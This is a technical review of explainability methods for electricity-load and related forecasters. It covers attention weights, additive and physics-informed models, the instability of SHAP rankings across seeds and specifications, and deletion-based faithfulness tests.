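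An engineer who wants to know which inputs a load forecaster used needs a faithful explanation, and the two sides disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest. Their experiments don't carry over directly to forecasting, because a classifier can often keep its decision when much of its input changes, while any change can alter a load forecast. More recent work on language models supports similar caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. Among the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, its attention to the word was 0.011 when it disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed.

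### The peak in Panama's load

*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) examines the question for electricity. Its forecaster turns the last 168 hours of Panama's load into an image, which an image transformer condenses into a summary vector. That vector supplies the query for an attention layer over the next 24 hours. Each of those hours has 15 inputs, made up of four weather variables at each of three places and three calendar variables. The model then forecasts the load for all 24 hours.

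The result is one attention weight per future hour. Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested whether the hour with the largest weight explains the forecast peak, using the 31 days of January 2019. The forecast's median error in peak timing was 0 hours, and it predicted the exact hour on 51.6% of days. The most-attended hour was typically 5 hours from the observed peak and never matched it. The forecast peak was closer to the observed peak on 27 days, the most-attended hour was closer on 2, and they tied on the other 2.

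The largest weight can be unreliable when many weights are nearly equal, so they also measured the total attention within an hour of the peak. Evenly spread attention would put 12.5% of the weight on those three hours. The model put about 14.5% there, or 1.16 times as much. The ratio was 1.11 around the forecast peak and 1.14 around the peak hour of the same day a week earlier.

The weights were not random, however, as the daily patterns had an average correlation of 0.83 with the overall average pattern. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced all the future weather with its average from the training data, the pattern became nearly uniform, and the figure of 1.16 fell to 1.00. They take this as a sign that the layer's role is to bring in information about future weather.

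That result follows largely from how attention weights are computed. The calendar inputs mark things like holidays, which normally stay the same all day, so with constant weather the 24 hours have almost identical inputs. Identical inputs have identical keys and scores, so softmax gives them equal weights. The test does rule out a strong built-in preference for certain hours regardless of the weather. But it measured only the effect on the weights, which doesn't show how much the load forecast depends on those weights.

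To check the role of chance, they trained the model with three random seeds and compared the runs on 30 days they all shared.

| Seed | Median peak error, forecast (hours) | Median peak error, most-attended hour | Days when the forecast was closer | Days when attention was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 26 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 22 | 2 |

The forecast was clearly better in every run, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the seed. In the third run, the most-attended hour was usually close to the peak. Attention near the observed peak also varied, from 1.12 to 1.56 times what an even spread would give, so the headline figure of 5 hours shouldn't be taken as typical of this design, let alone of attention in general.

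For this model, the study rules out presenting the most-attended hour on a chart as the reason for the peak. It leaves open whether attention explains anything else about the forecast. As Akamatsu and Yamanaka acknowledge, there was never a strong reason to expect the most-attended hour to match the peak. One set of weights serves all 24 forecast hours, the hours it covers contain weather and calendar data but no load, and weather can affect demand with a delay.

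The forecaster also timed the peak no better than simply repeating the load from a week earlier. Both had a median error of 0 hours and got the exact hour 51.6% of the time. The model may have learned the timing entirely from past load, in which case the attention over future hours would have played no part in locating the peak. The test covers one model and one month, and uses weather records in place of weather forecasts. Still, a chart of these weights would have looked stable and sensible, and a control room could not have used it to spot forecast errors, because the gap between the most-attended hour and the forecast peak had almost no correlation (0.08) with the forecast's error.

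### Forecasts that are sums of parts

An additive model has the form

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

where each $f$ is a curve for one input. The curves can be smooth functions that a statistician fits, or small neural networks, in which case the model is called a neural additive model. If the temperature curve has a value of 3 gigawatts at 35 °C, temperature adds 3 gigawatts to every forecast for that temperature. SHAP with marginal sampling would return the same curve, shifted so that its average is zero. The price is that the curves can't interact unless the modeller adds a term for it. The model would otherwise add the same 3 gigawatts at 3 a.m. and at 3 p.m.

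Additive models for load don't need many inputs. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) adapts one that Vilmarest and Goude built for a day-ahead forecasting competition. Its inputs are the day of the week, temperature, two past loads, the time of year and a time trend.

Other forecasters split the load itself into parts that add up. The additive model in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* also has a trend made of straight segments, and it uses a neural network to calculate the contribution of the last 15 days of load. An operator can see how much recent load contributed to tomorrow's forecast, but would need another method to see which of the 15 days mattered.

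Gao, Hu and colleagues used a similar division for 12 districts of Beijing in *TgDLF2.0* (2022). They calculated a smoothed weekly trend from past data and had a transformer forecast only the fluctuations around it. The average squared error was 0.091 for the trend alone, 0.057 for a plain transformer and 0.051 for the combination. Adding the trend made the transformer more accurate, but most of the combination's improvement over the trend alone came from the transformer, which is not readable.

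Jiang, Li and Chen (2024), in *Interpretable Short-Term Load Forecasting via Multi-Scale Temporal Decomposition*, split Belgian load into trends and remainders at five time scales and combined the parts with learned coefficients. Their model's average error was 3,480 megawatts, compared with 3,630 for a neural additive model, 4,310 for an LSTM and 4,330 for a transformer. The two readable models had the lowest errors, but the sizes of the errors are doubtful because the reported mean squared error is about ten times the square of the reported root mean squared error. On rescaled data, the best model's mean squared error was 0.52, so it missed about half of the variation in load.

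### Adding physics

Physics-informed load models use what engineers know about demand, mainly that heating and cooling raise it. Abubakkar and colleagues used this to train their Texas forecaster. They fitted a curve of load against temperature, made of two parabolas that meet at 18.5 °C. At 35 °C, the curve gives about 69,500 megawatts. Training penalizes the network when its forecast is too far from the curve, and also when the load changes by more than about 4,800 megawatts in an hour.

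Over 2024 and 2025, the model's average error for the next hour's load was 1.18%, compared with 1.41% for an earlier transformer from the same line of research and 2.20% for an LSTM. The best evidence that the physics helped is a comparison of the same model with and without the physics penalties. On the 142 extreme events, the typical error was 14.7% lower with the penalties (1,587 megawatts) than without them (1,861 megawatts).

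The penalties improved the forecasts but did not make the network more readable, so Abubakkar and colleagues still needed SHAP. A penalty in training makes large departures from the temperature curve less likely, but it does not ensure that forecasts agree with the curve, although they write that it does. The curve was also itself fitted to past data.

SHAPformer is a better guide to how much accuracy a model loses when it is designed for explanation. Its typical error on German load was only about 1% higher than the ordinary transformer's, and an operator may well accept that to get explanations that don't rely on impossible inputs.

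*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) builds the physics into the model's structure instead. The model's core measures how far the temperature is below 15.5 °C or above 18.5 °C, now and in past hours, and constrains the signs of these effects so that harsher weather can't lower heating or cooling demand. Boosted trees then correct the core's errors. The core is easy to read, and because past load isn't among its inputs, it can't attribute a heatwave's effect to the previous day's demand. But temperature is also an input to the trees, so the core's curve may not show the model's whole response to temperature.

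### When the parts overlap

An additive model's forecast is exactly the sum of its parts, so readers can see how the model produced it without inventing values for a missing input. Correlated inputs remain a problem, because training may not determine which of several possible divisions into parts the model learns.

The invented grid with solar power and a clock, where fossil plants generate 50 gigawatts at 4 a.m. and 30 at noon, shows this in an additive model. All three of these models start from 50 and fit the data perfectly:

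| Model | Solar part at noon (GW) | Clock part at noon (GW) | Forecast at noon (GW) | Forecast in a total eclipse at noon (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All solar | −20 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Half and half | −10 | −10 | 30 | 40 |
| All clock | 0 | −20 | 30 | 30 |

Each model's parts describe that model correctly, and an operator could see from them which model to distrust in an eclipse. A conditional SHAP plot couldn't show this, because it would be the same for all three models. But the parts can't show how much fossil generation solar power really displaces, because every version fits the data equally well.

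In the Belgian study, Jiang and colleagues compared their model's coefficients with those of the neural additive model. The coefficients for humidity were similar (−0.34 and −0.33), but those for wind speed (−0.03 and +0.26) and dew point (−0.02 and +0.20) differed. Dew point depends on temperature and humidity, which were also inputs, so the models may have divided the same information differently.

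Apart from the problem of correlation, the coefficients in Jiang and colleagues' model are hard to interpret because each one multiplies the output of a small network. Flipping the signs of both the coefficient and the network's output would leave the forecasts unchanged, as would doubling one and halving the other. Neither the sign nor the size of a coefficient therefore shows how wind affects load. A plot of the coefficient times the network's output would show how wind affects the forecast.

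Past load causes the most common overlap in practice. In a long heatwave, yesterday's load already reflects the heat, so the heat may have mattered a lot even if the temperature part is small.

Modellers can choose among the possible divisions, for example by penalising correlation between the parts during training. This makes the result more consistent, but the split of the shared contribution then depends on the penalty rather than the evidence. As with SHAP values, grouping the overlapping inputs is safer. In the invented grid, solar and the clock jointly contribute −20 gigawatts at noon in all three models.

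## Whether the same explanation comes back

When several inputs carry the same information, training can divide the credit among them in many ways, so an analyst who repeats an explanation may get a different result. The result can change with the background sample of past cases, the random seed used in training, and the type or specification of the model. Analysts often make these choices for convenience, and people who see only the final chart can't tell how much the result depended on them.

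### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually compare two rankings of inputs with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $d$ is the difference between an input's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one explanation of a carbon-price forecast ranks the inputs as coal, gas, electricity, oil and share prices, and another ranks them as electricity, coal, oil, gas and share prices. The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 0.5, and only share prices have the same position in both rankings.

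The rank correlation can stay high even when the top of the list changes. If the first two of 20 inputs swap places, it is still above 0.99. A flip rate is more direct because it measures how often two particular inputs change order when the analyst retrains the model. A flip rate of 50% means that either order is equally likely.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose scoring each input by dividing the standard deviation of its SHAP values across retrained models by its average importance. An input that typically contributes 2 gigawatts and varies by 0.5 between models scores 0.25. They also plot the score against importance and divide both at the median, so half the inputs always count as stable. For a dataset on breast tumours, this put area and perimeter among the "robust drivers", although both scored about 0.9 to 1.0. Their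 companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), reports a flip rate of 48% for the same pair.

### Background samples and carbon prices

Begum and colleagues measured the effect of the background sample on a carbon-price forecaster. Their network has about 36,000 weights and uses market prices and a record of 26 regulatory events in the EU and California to predict the change in the S&P EU carbon index over the next five trading days. The prices are daily values of three S&P carbon indices (global, Californian and EU) for 3,014 business days, from 31 July 2014 to 17 February 2026. The test period covers 423 business days, from 28 June 2024 to 10 February 2026, and follows a ten-day gap that prevents overlapping targets from leaking into training.

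The network's typical error was 0.0475, or nearly 5%, compared with 0.0365 for a random walk, which predicts no change. The network ranked seventh of eight methods, none of which had a positive R² on price changes. Its R² of 0.84 on price levels was not evidence of skill, because the random walk scored 0.91.

The network did best at predicting whether the price would rise or fall. It was right 58.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a simple model based on past price changes. But each forecast covers five days, so the 423 forecasts span only about 85 separate periods. At those rates, the network would be right in about 50 of the 85 periods and the simple model in about 46, a difference that chance could easily produce.

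Begum and colleagues then ran KernelSHAP five times on the same network and the same days, changing only the background sample. The input rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.54, and the top input changed in 40% of the runs. A programming error is an unlikely cause, because they had checked their KernelSHAP code against a model with known Shapley values. Each ranking may be correct for its own background sample, but a paper with a single SHAP plot shows only one of them.

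Even identical rankings would have shown very little about carbon prices, because this network's forecasts are less accurate than a forecast of "no change", and inputs that move them away from "no change" usually make them worse. The network's lack of skill may also have made the rankings less stable, since a slightly different baseline is enough to reorder the inputs if none of them has a strong, consistent effect on the forecast.

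The background mattered less when Caraker and colleagues explained one small neural network, trained on the tumour data, 20 times. With backgrounds of 50 cases, 11% of the 435 pairs of inputs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 4% for backgrounds of 200 cases. A larger background is therefore an effective remedy, and it only requires more computing time.

The carbon-price network also has an attention layer that weighs regulatory events against market data. Begum and colleagues picked out the 42 days on which it gave policy the most attention. None fell within ten days of a documented EU event, though 1.4 would be expected by chance. The result was the same for all nine settings they tried, and attention on average rose as an event got older. This is weak evidence against the attention layer, because the test period contained only two EU events and 42 days picked at random would miss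 both about a quarter of the time. But there is no evidence that the layer responds to EU events, although a chart of "policy attention" would have suggested that it does.

### Training again with another seed

Retraining had a much larger effect than changing the background. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the tumour data with different seeds, and 87% of input pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Area and perimeter, whose correlation is 0.98, changed order 40% of the time across the retrained networks and never when only the background changed.

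Seeds probably don't account for all of the 87%. In these experiments, each seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the test set for the boosted trees, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

Rankings can also agree perfectly between seeds because the seed has no effect. The boosted-tree program XGBoost has no random steps when its sampling of rows and columns is turned off, so every seed gives the same model and the same ranking. When Caraker and colleagues then fixed the seed and trained it on 50 different samples of the rows, 45 pairs became unstable. A grid operator who retrains a load model every month changes the rows each time, so the explanation may change even if the seed does not.

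The inputs of a load forecaster often include several versions of one series, such as the latest value and a moving average. Caraker and colleagues simulated this with 30 inputs derived from five series and trained 50 boosted-tree models. One series and its moving average had a correlation of 0.996 and a flip rate of 51%. Of the 30 pairs derived from the same series, eight had flip rates above 10%. The average flip rate was higher for pairs from unrelated groups of series (14%) than for those from the same series (9%). Correlation is therefore not the only cause, since any two inputs of nearly equal importance can trade places.

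### Why no ranking can avoid this

Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of inputs can have three properties at once when inputs are collinear, which means strongly correlated:

- It is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order.

The proof can be illustrated with two correlated inputs of a load forecaster, such as today's temperature and yesterday's. Today's temperature has the larger attribution in one trained network, and yesterday's has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking has to put one input first. A stable ranking has to use the same order for both networks, so either order is unfaithful to one network.

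The only premise is that two such networks exist. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their premise is very close to their conclusion, because one fixed ranking cannot match two models that disagree. The practical question is how often trained models disagree.

When two inputs have exactly the same role in the data, models must disagree about which matters more, and each order should come up half the time if training does not favour either column. Real inputs are rarely so alike. In a set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and no correlated pair in the data was unstable. The paper does not establish how different two inputs must be for their order to be stable.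 In its two simulations of inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate was 48% in one and zero in the other.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is, training 20 boosted-tree models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this rule, 52 (68%) were unstable. The survey did not measure whether the "most important feature" changed, although the paper's introduction describes the result that way.

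Under this rule, datasets with many inputs are also more likely to count as unstable, because they contain more pairs. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a lower bound, because testing 20 models detects only about a third of the pairs that truly change order 10% of the time. However, a pair that changes order only 5% of the time still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and among hundreds of pairs some will. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but not that most published top-ranked inputs are wrong.

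Several of the stronger results, including one on boosted trees, need more than the premise about disagreeing models. Once a tree has used one of two correlated inputs, the errors left for later trees slightly favour that input, and the advantage builds up over many trees. Caraker and colleagues named this first-mover bias. Under their assumptions, the favoured input gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the credit of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, the trees used the favoured input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth.

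The proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The result for the ratio depends on nine assumptions about models, and the results on averaging explanations depend on all sixteen in the paper. One of these is that an input's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. In tests on real models, the ratio between attribution and split count varied by 35% to 66%.

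For neural networks, the theorem applies if each training run comes to favour one input in a correlated group and that input could be any of them. Caraker and colleagues argue that random starting weights make this plausible, but they have not proved it, and they label their extension to very wide networks a conjecture. The evidence for neural networks therefore comes from experiments such as the one on tumours. There is also some evidence of flips in attention weights. Across five fine-tuned copies of a small language model, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had a flip rate above 10%, and training for three times as long did not change that figure.

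### Adding country differences to the model

Different types of model can produce different explanations of the same data, as SHAPformer and the ordinary transformer did on German load. Changing the specification within one type of model can alter the explanation just as much.

Ginkus (2026), in *Assessment of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Using Hotspot Analysis and Machine Learning Methods*, modelled greenhouse gas emissions per person in 25 European countries from 2000 to 2023. The inputs were energy use per person, energy intensity, income, cold weather, the carbon price, the fuel mix and the structure of the economy. They were from the same year as the emissions, so the models estimated emissions rather than forecasting them. Ginkus used boosted trees, not deep learning, but the same problem can arise in any flexible model trained on data from several countries.

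One version of the model treated every country-year alike. The other added a separate starting level and a straight-line trend for each country, to account for lasting differences between countries that the inputs don't capture. The table compares the two versions on the test years.

| | Without country terms | With country terms |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, 2022 (tonnes per person) | 0.442 | 0.377 |
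| Typical error, 2023 (tonnes per person) | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Top two inputs' share of total SHAP importance | about 50% | about 30% |
| Rank of renewables' share of electricity and heat | 7th | 1st |

Adding country terms barely changed the accuracy, but an adviser would draw different lessons from the two rankings. Without country terms, energy use per person and the share of coal, peat and shale in electricity and heat accounted for half the total importance. With them, the share of renewables ranked first and the importance was more evenly spread. Explanations of single forecasts changed too. For Germany and Spain in 2022, energy use per person dominated the explanation from the model without country terms, while the model with them spread the importance across several inputs.

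Ginkus's explanation is that the first model used its inputs to identify countries. In the data, 96% of the variation in energy use per person is between countries, and the share is above 80% for 13 of the 19 inputs that Ginkus lists. A tree that splits on energy use is therefore partly separating one group of countries from another, and SHAP attributes the effects of everything else that differs between those countries to energy use. In the second model, the country terms account for these differences, and the SHAP chart has no bar for them.

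There are good reasons to prefer the second model. The median country's average error fell from 0.232 to 0.126 tonnes per person, and the errors no longer formed clusters of neighbouring countries. Overall accuracy does not reveal either improvement. The second model is still not clearly the right one, because a linear model with country terms had lower errors than both in the test years (0.346 and 0.511), although it did worse in one of the three earlier validation periods. The linear model would have given a third set of attributions.

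### Averages, ties and intervals

The simplest remedy for SHAP values that change with the random seed is to average them over many models. When inputs are correlated, some models happen to rely more on one input and some on another, and averaging cancels out these differences. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH. In its full form, it trains 200 boosted-tree models with varied settings, keeps the accurate ones and averages the SHAP values of up to 30 that use the inputs in different ways.

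They repeated each method 50 times on three datasets. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the repetitions.

| Dataset | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours (30 inputs) | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors (81 inputs) | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices (8 inputs) | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging over seeds, which needs no special software. A single larger model doesn't help. On the superconductor data, one model with about as many trees as all of DASH's models together scored only 0.721, presumably because a longer sequence of trees lets first-mover bias build up further. Averaging works less well when the inputs interact. In simulations with a correlation of 0.95, the score rose from 0.801 for a single model to 0.884 for DASH when the effects were non-linear, and from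 0.952 to 0.977 when they were linear.

The number of models needed depends on the pair of inputs. To bring the flip rate down to 5%, Caraker and colleagues derive

$$M \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two inputs' importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. Suppose temperature averages 0.50 gigawatts and humidity 0.45, and the gap typically varies by 0.20. Then 44 models are needed. For area and perimeter in the tumour data, the formula gives about 120. With 25 models, the measured flip rate for that pair was still 30%. It was zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 was probably the same average.

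Whether this is practical depends on the model. For Shin and colleagues' emulators, 25 final training runs would take about 21 minutes for the boosted trees and 18 days for the transformer. In Caraker and colleagues' tests, DASH took only 3.2 times as long as the usual workflow, because that workflow already trains 30 candidate models to find the best one.

If two inputs are equally important, the correct result is a tie, however many models the analyst trains. Their averages will still differ slightly, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. In the example, temperature and humidity score 1.25 with 25 models, so they tie. With 100 models and the same gap, they score 2.5 and temperature ranks first. A tie can therefore mean either that the inputs are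 equally important or that the analyst trained too few models. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total for a correlated group, which is usually stable, and stating that the order within it is not stable.

An analyst can also give each input an interval and rank only the pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Caraker and colleagues compared this with other methods on simulated data with correlated inputs:

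| Method | Flip rate, correlation 0.5 | Flip rate, correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 18.7% | 40 of 40 |
| One model, SHAP resampled | 16.2% | 18.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Average of 25 models | 3.8% | 3.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Intervals | 0.2% | 3.1% | about 22 of 40 |

The intervals have a low flip rate because they leave almost half the pairs unranked. In the second row, they are calculated by resampling the cases for a single model. This covers the uncertainty in estimating that model's SHAP values but not the uncertainty from training, so the flip rate stays the same. Intervals meant to cover variation between training seeds have to be calculated from retrained models.

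Averaging attributions across training runs loses the explanation of the individual model. Suppose half of all training runs on the invented grid produce the forecaster that uses only solar output, and half produce the one that uses only the clock. At 4 a.m., the averaged attributions are +5 gigawatts for solar output and +5 for the clock. These averages are a fair description of the training process but are wrong for every forecaster it produces. An operator could not use them to tell whether the model in the control room will fail in an eclipse.

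A utility can avoid this mismatch by also averaging the models' forecasts and using the average in operation, but it must then run all the models every day. If every model has the same background sample, the averaged SHAP values add up exactly to the averaged forecast minus its baseline. This works only if the analyst averages the values with their signs, as in the full version of DASH. The simpler recipe in *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute values, which can rank inputs but do not add up to a forecast.

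Averaging over seeds does not remove the effect of the choice of specification. If the European model without country terms were trained a thousand times with different seeds, the average would probably still rank energy use and coal ahead of renewables, and the narrow interval around that result would be misleading. An analyst can instead repeat the explanation for each reasonable specification and report the findings that all of them share. In both of Ginkus's models, energy use per person and the coal share were among the top three inputs, while the rank of renewables depended on whether the model included country terms.

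## Testing an explanation against the forecaster

An explanation can be the same on every run and still misdescribe the forecaster. Analysts can check for this because they can run the forecaster on any input. If an explanation ranks temperature as the most important input to tomorrow's load forecast, changing the temperature should change that forecast more than changing any other input.

### Deleting and inserting inputs

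In a deletion test, the analyst ranks the inputs of one forecast by the size of their attributions, replaces them one by one, largest first, with a neutral value such as the average, and records how far the forecast has moved after each step. The analyst then repeats the replacements in random order. If the ranking is faithful, the forecast moves further in the first few steps than it does in random order. An insertion test starts with all inputs at their neutral values and restores the actual values in ranked order. The forecast should then return to its original value faster than in random order.

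Suppose a forecaster predicts 50 gigawatts for tomorrow evening, and 40 when its four inputs have their average values. Yesterday's load accounts for 6 gigawatts of the 10-gigawatt difference, temperature for 3, humidity for 1 and wind for none, and the effects add up. The table shows how many gigawatts the forecast has moved after each deletion. The last column gives the area under the line through these points, starting from zero and plotted against the share of inputs deleted.

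| Order of deletion | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's load, temperature, humidity, wind | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Temperature, wind, yesterday's load, humidity | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Random (average of all orders) | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 5.0 |

A ranking's score is its area minus the area for a random ranking. The correct ranking scores 2.5. The second ranking scores zero because it puts wind, which the model ignores, ahead of yesterday's load. The insertion test gives the same scores here, but the two tests can disagree when inputs interact.

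The score also depends on the forecaster, so it is a fair way to compare explanations of one model but not of different models. If each input accounted for 2.5 gigawatts, every ranking would score zero, including a correct one.

Some studies use a test that is much easier to pass. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems, measures the "fidelity" of SHAP by checking that the attributions and the baseline add up to the forecast. Even an arbitrary division of the credit can pass this test. The study also ran a more useful check, recalculating SHAP values after small changes to the inputs, and found that the values for its energy network were highly sensitive to those changes.

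### Inputs the model never saw

The main weakness of deletion, shared with marginal sampling, is that it creates cases unlike any in the training data, such as a heatwave combined with a mild day's load. If the forecast then changes a lot, the input may be important, or the network may be behaving erratically on an unfamiliar combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites experiments by Hooker and colleagues in which erratic behaviour could account for all of an explanation's apparent faithfulness. It also cites Slack and colleagues, who showed that LIME and KernelSHAP can produce harmless-looking explanations of a model that discriminates on real cases, because both methods query the model on artificial ones.

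The choice of replacement value can also favour one explanation method. Marginal SHAP measures how the forecast changes when values from the background sample replace an input, so it has an advantage in a deletion test that draws its replacements the same way.

Replacing deleted values with more realistic ones helps. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, replace a deleted stretch of a series with its usual seasonal pattern at the current level. For example, if a week's load averages 50 gigawatts with a standard deviation of 5, and load at 6 p.m. is usually 0.8 standard deviations above average, a deleted 6 p.m. value becomes 54 gigawatts.

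Zheng and colleagues' forecaster, IB-Forecast, uses the same rule internally. It splits the past data into short stretches, and on-off gates select the stretches whose departures from the seasonal pattern can affect the forecast. The selected stretches are the explanation. They report low forecast errors using only 14% to 20% of the observations, and their explanations outperformed gradient-based, occlusion-based and optimisation-based ones on every dataset.

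This test favors IB-Forecast, however, because it learned from inputs with the same kind of gap. An ordinary load forecaster did not, so its forecasts might still be erratic. The guarantee that unselected observations cannot affect the forecast is also limited, because the model calculates the average and spread from the whole window, and the network that sets the gates takes every observation as input. An unselected hour can therefore still change the forecast by shifting the average or changing which gates open.

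### Series with known answers

Researchers can avoid deletion by testing explanations on synthetic data. Because they generate the series, they know which part matters and can check whether the explanation identifies it.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used this approach to check the deletion test itself in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each series had 150 steps of random noise, with a pattern such as a pulse or a wave added at a random place. They trained networks to distinguish two classes of series, which differed in the height or length of the pattern. They then scored three attribution methods both by how well high attributions coincided with the pattern and by a deletion test.

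The two scores often contradicted each other. Attributions located the pattern better for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but deletion scores were better for the other class in six. The correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291 across datasets and classes. The result may not carry over in full to forecasters, because the models tested were classifiers, but it shows that a good deletion score is weak evidence that an explanation has found the right part of a series.

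Tests against known answers can also mislead, because the model may not have learned the pattern the researcher planted. A network may recognise a sudden rise in level from its edges alone, and a faithful explanation that highlights only the edges then scores badly. Baer (2026), describing *xaitimesynth*, a package for generating data with planted patterns, warns that a model may also exploit an unintended shortcut. For instance, rescaling every series to the same variance flattens the noise around a higher pattern, and a network could use the flatter noise instead of the pattern.

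The same can happen with load. In the invented region where load followed temperature, the forecaster repeated yesterday's load. A faithful explanation of it would rank yesterday's load first, and so would fail a test that required temperature to rank first.

### Four datasets and no consistent winner

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) compared explanations of MOMENT, a pretrained time-series forecaster. They asked which of the last 128 time steps mattered for each of the next 72. Their datasets were ETTh1 (readings from an electricity transformer), exchange rates, influenza-like illness and weather.

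The test replaces the top-ranked past steps with the dataset average. A forecast step passes if its value changes by at least a set percentage, and by at least a set multiple of the change from deleting random and bottom-ranked steps. The table shows the percentage of forecast steps that passed.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow (new) | Semantic flow with local linear models (new) |
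|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| Illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 | 72.1 |

TimeSHAP, which selects and scores time steps with KernelSHAP, passed the test on 99.1% of steps in the transformer data but only 44.4% in the illness data, where integrated gradients did much better. TimeSHAP also led on the weather data, where even attention weights beat integrated gradients. On the exchange-rate and illness data, attention did worse than a random ranking. A utility therefore can't choose a method based on its results on another organization's data.

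Different measures also give conflicting results on the same dataset. Attention had a 54.2% pass rate on weather steps, but on average, deleting the least-attended past steps changed the forecast slightly more than deleting the most-attended ones. The pass rate also depends on thresholds whose values Li and colleagues don't report.

Semantic flow, the new method, measures how much the model's internal representation changes each time the input window moves forward one step. It scores each past step by adding up these changes, starting from the newest. The changes are never negative, so in the formula as printed the running total can only grow from one end of the window to the other. The ranking therefore follows the order of time, whatever the forecast. In the published example the high scores are at the recent end, so the method in effect ranks the newest step first.

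A rule that ignored the model and always named the latest steps would get the same pass rates. The 96.3% pass rate on weather is good evidence that MOMENT depends heavily on recent values, but not that semantic flow discovered anything about a particular forecast. Replacing the newest values with a constant also creates a sudden jump in the input right before the forecast, so a large change in the forecast is hard to interpret.

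### Passing on average, failing on single series

An average score can be good even when many individual explanations are bad. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) explains a neural network that forecasts 16 days of grocery sales for 174,685 shop-product combinations. On 30 randomly chosen series, the attributions' ranking of inputs beat a random order in both deletion and insertion tests, and the result held for five different background samples.

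| Test | Average score | Standard deviation across series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The small p-values are strong evidence that the average score is not zero. But the scores vary so much that, if they are roughly normally distributed, the explanations would do no better than random for about 18% of series on deletion and about 27% on insertion. Kechyn also warns that single series can depart substantially from the average. This matters to a manager who orders stock for one product or an operator who looks at one substation, because each sees only a single series.

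The test that the explanation passed probably evaluated SHAP values, not the method Kechyn proposes, because it ranks individual input positions and uses a SHAP background sample. Kechyn's method reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order and credits each group with the change it causes in the forecast. These credits always add up, but they depend on the order, as in the example of electricity demand and carbon intensity.

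In 40 series with a fair mix of promotion days and ordinary days, the typical attribution was about the same size on both kinds of day (a median ratio of 1.02), and the ratio was above 2 in only about a fifth of the series. Kechyn takes this as a finding about the forecaster and states that it is not evidence about whether promotions cause sales.

### Tests on electricity data

In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) tested explanations of household electricity use. They predicted the yearly use per square metre of 1,262 Irish homes from 14 characteristics, such as dwelling type, number of adults and electric heating. They applied SHAP and LIME to boosted trees and compared them with a linear regression and an additive model.

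| | SHAP on trees | LIME on trees | Additive model | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the model | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.613 | 0.535 |
| Consistency | 100% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 14.3% |
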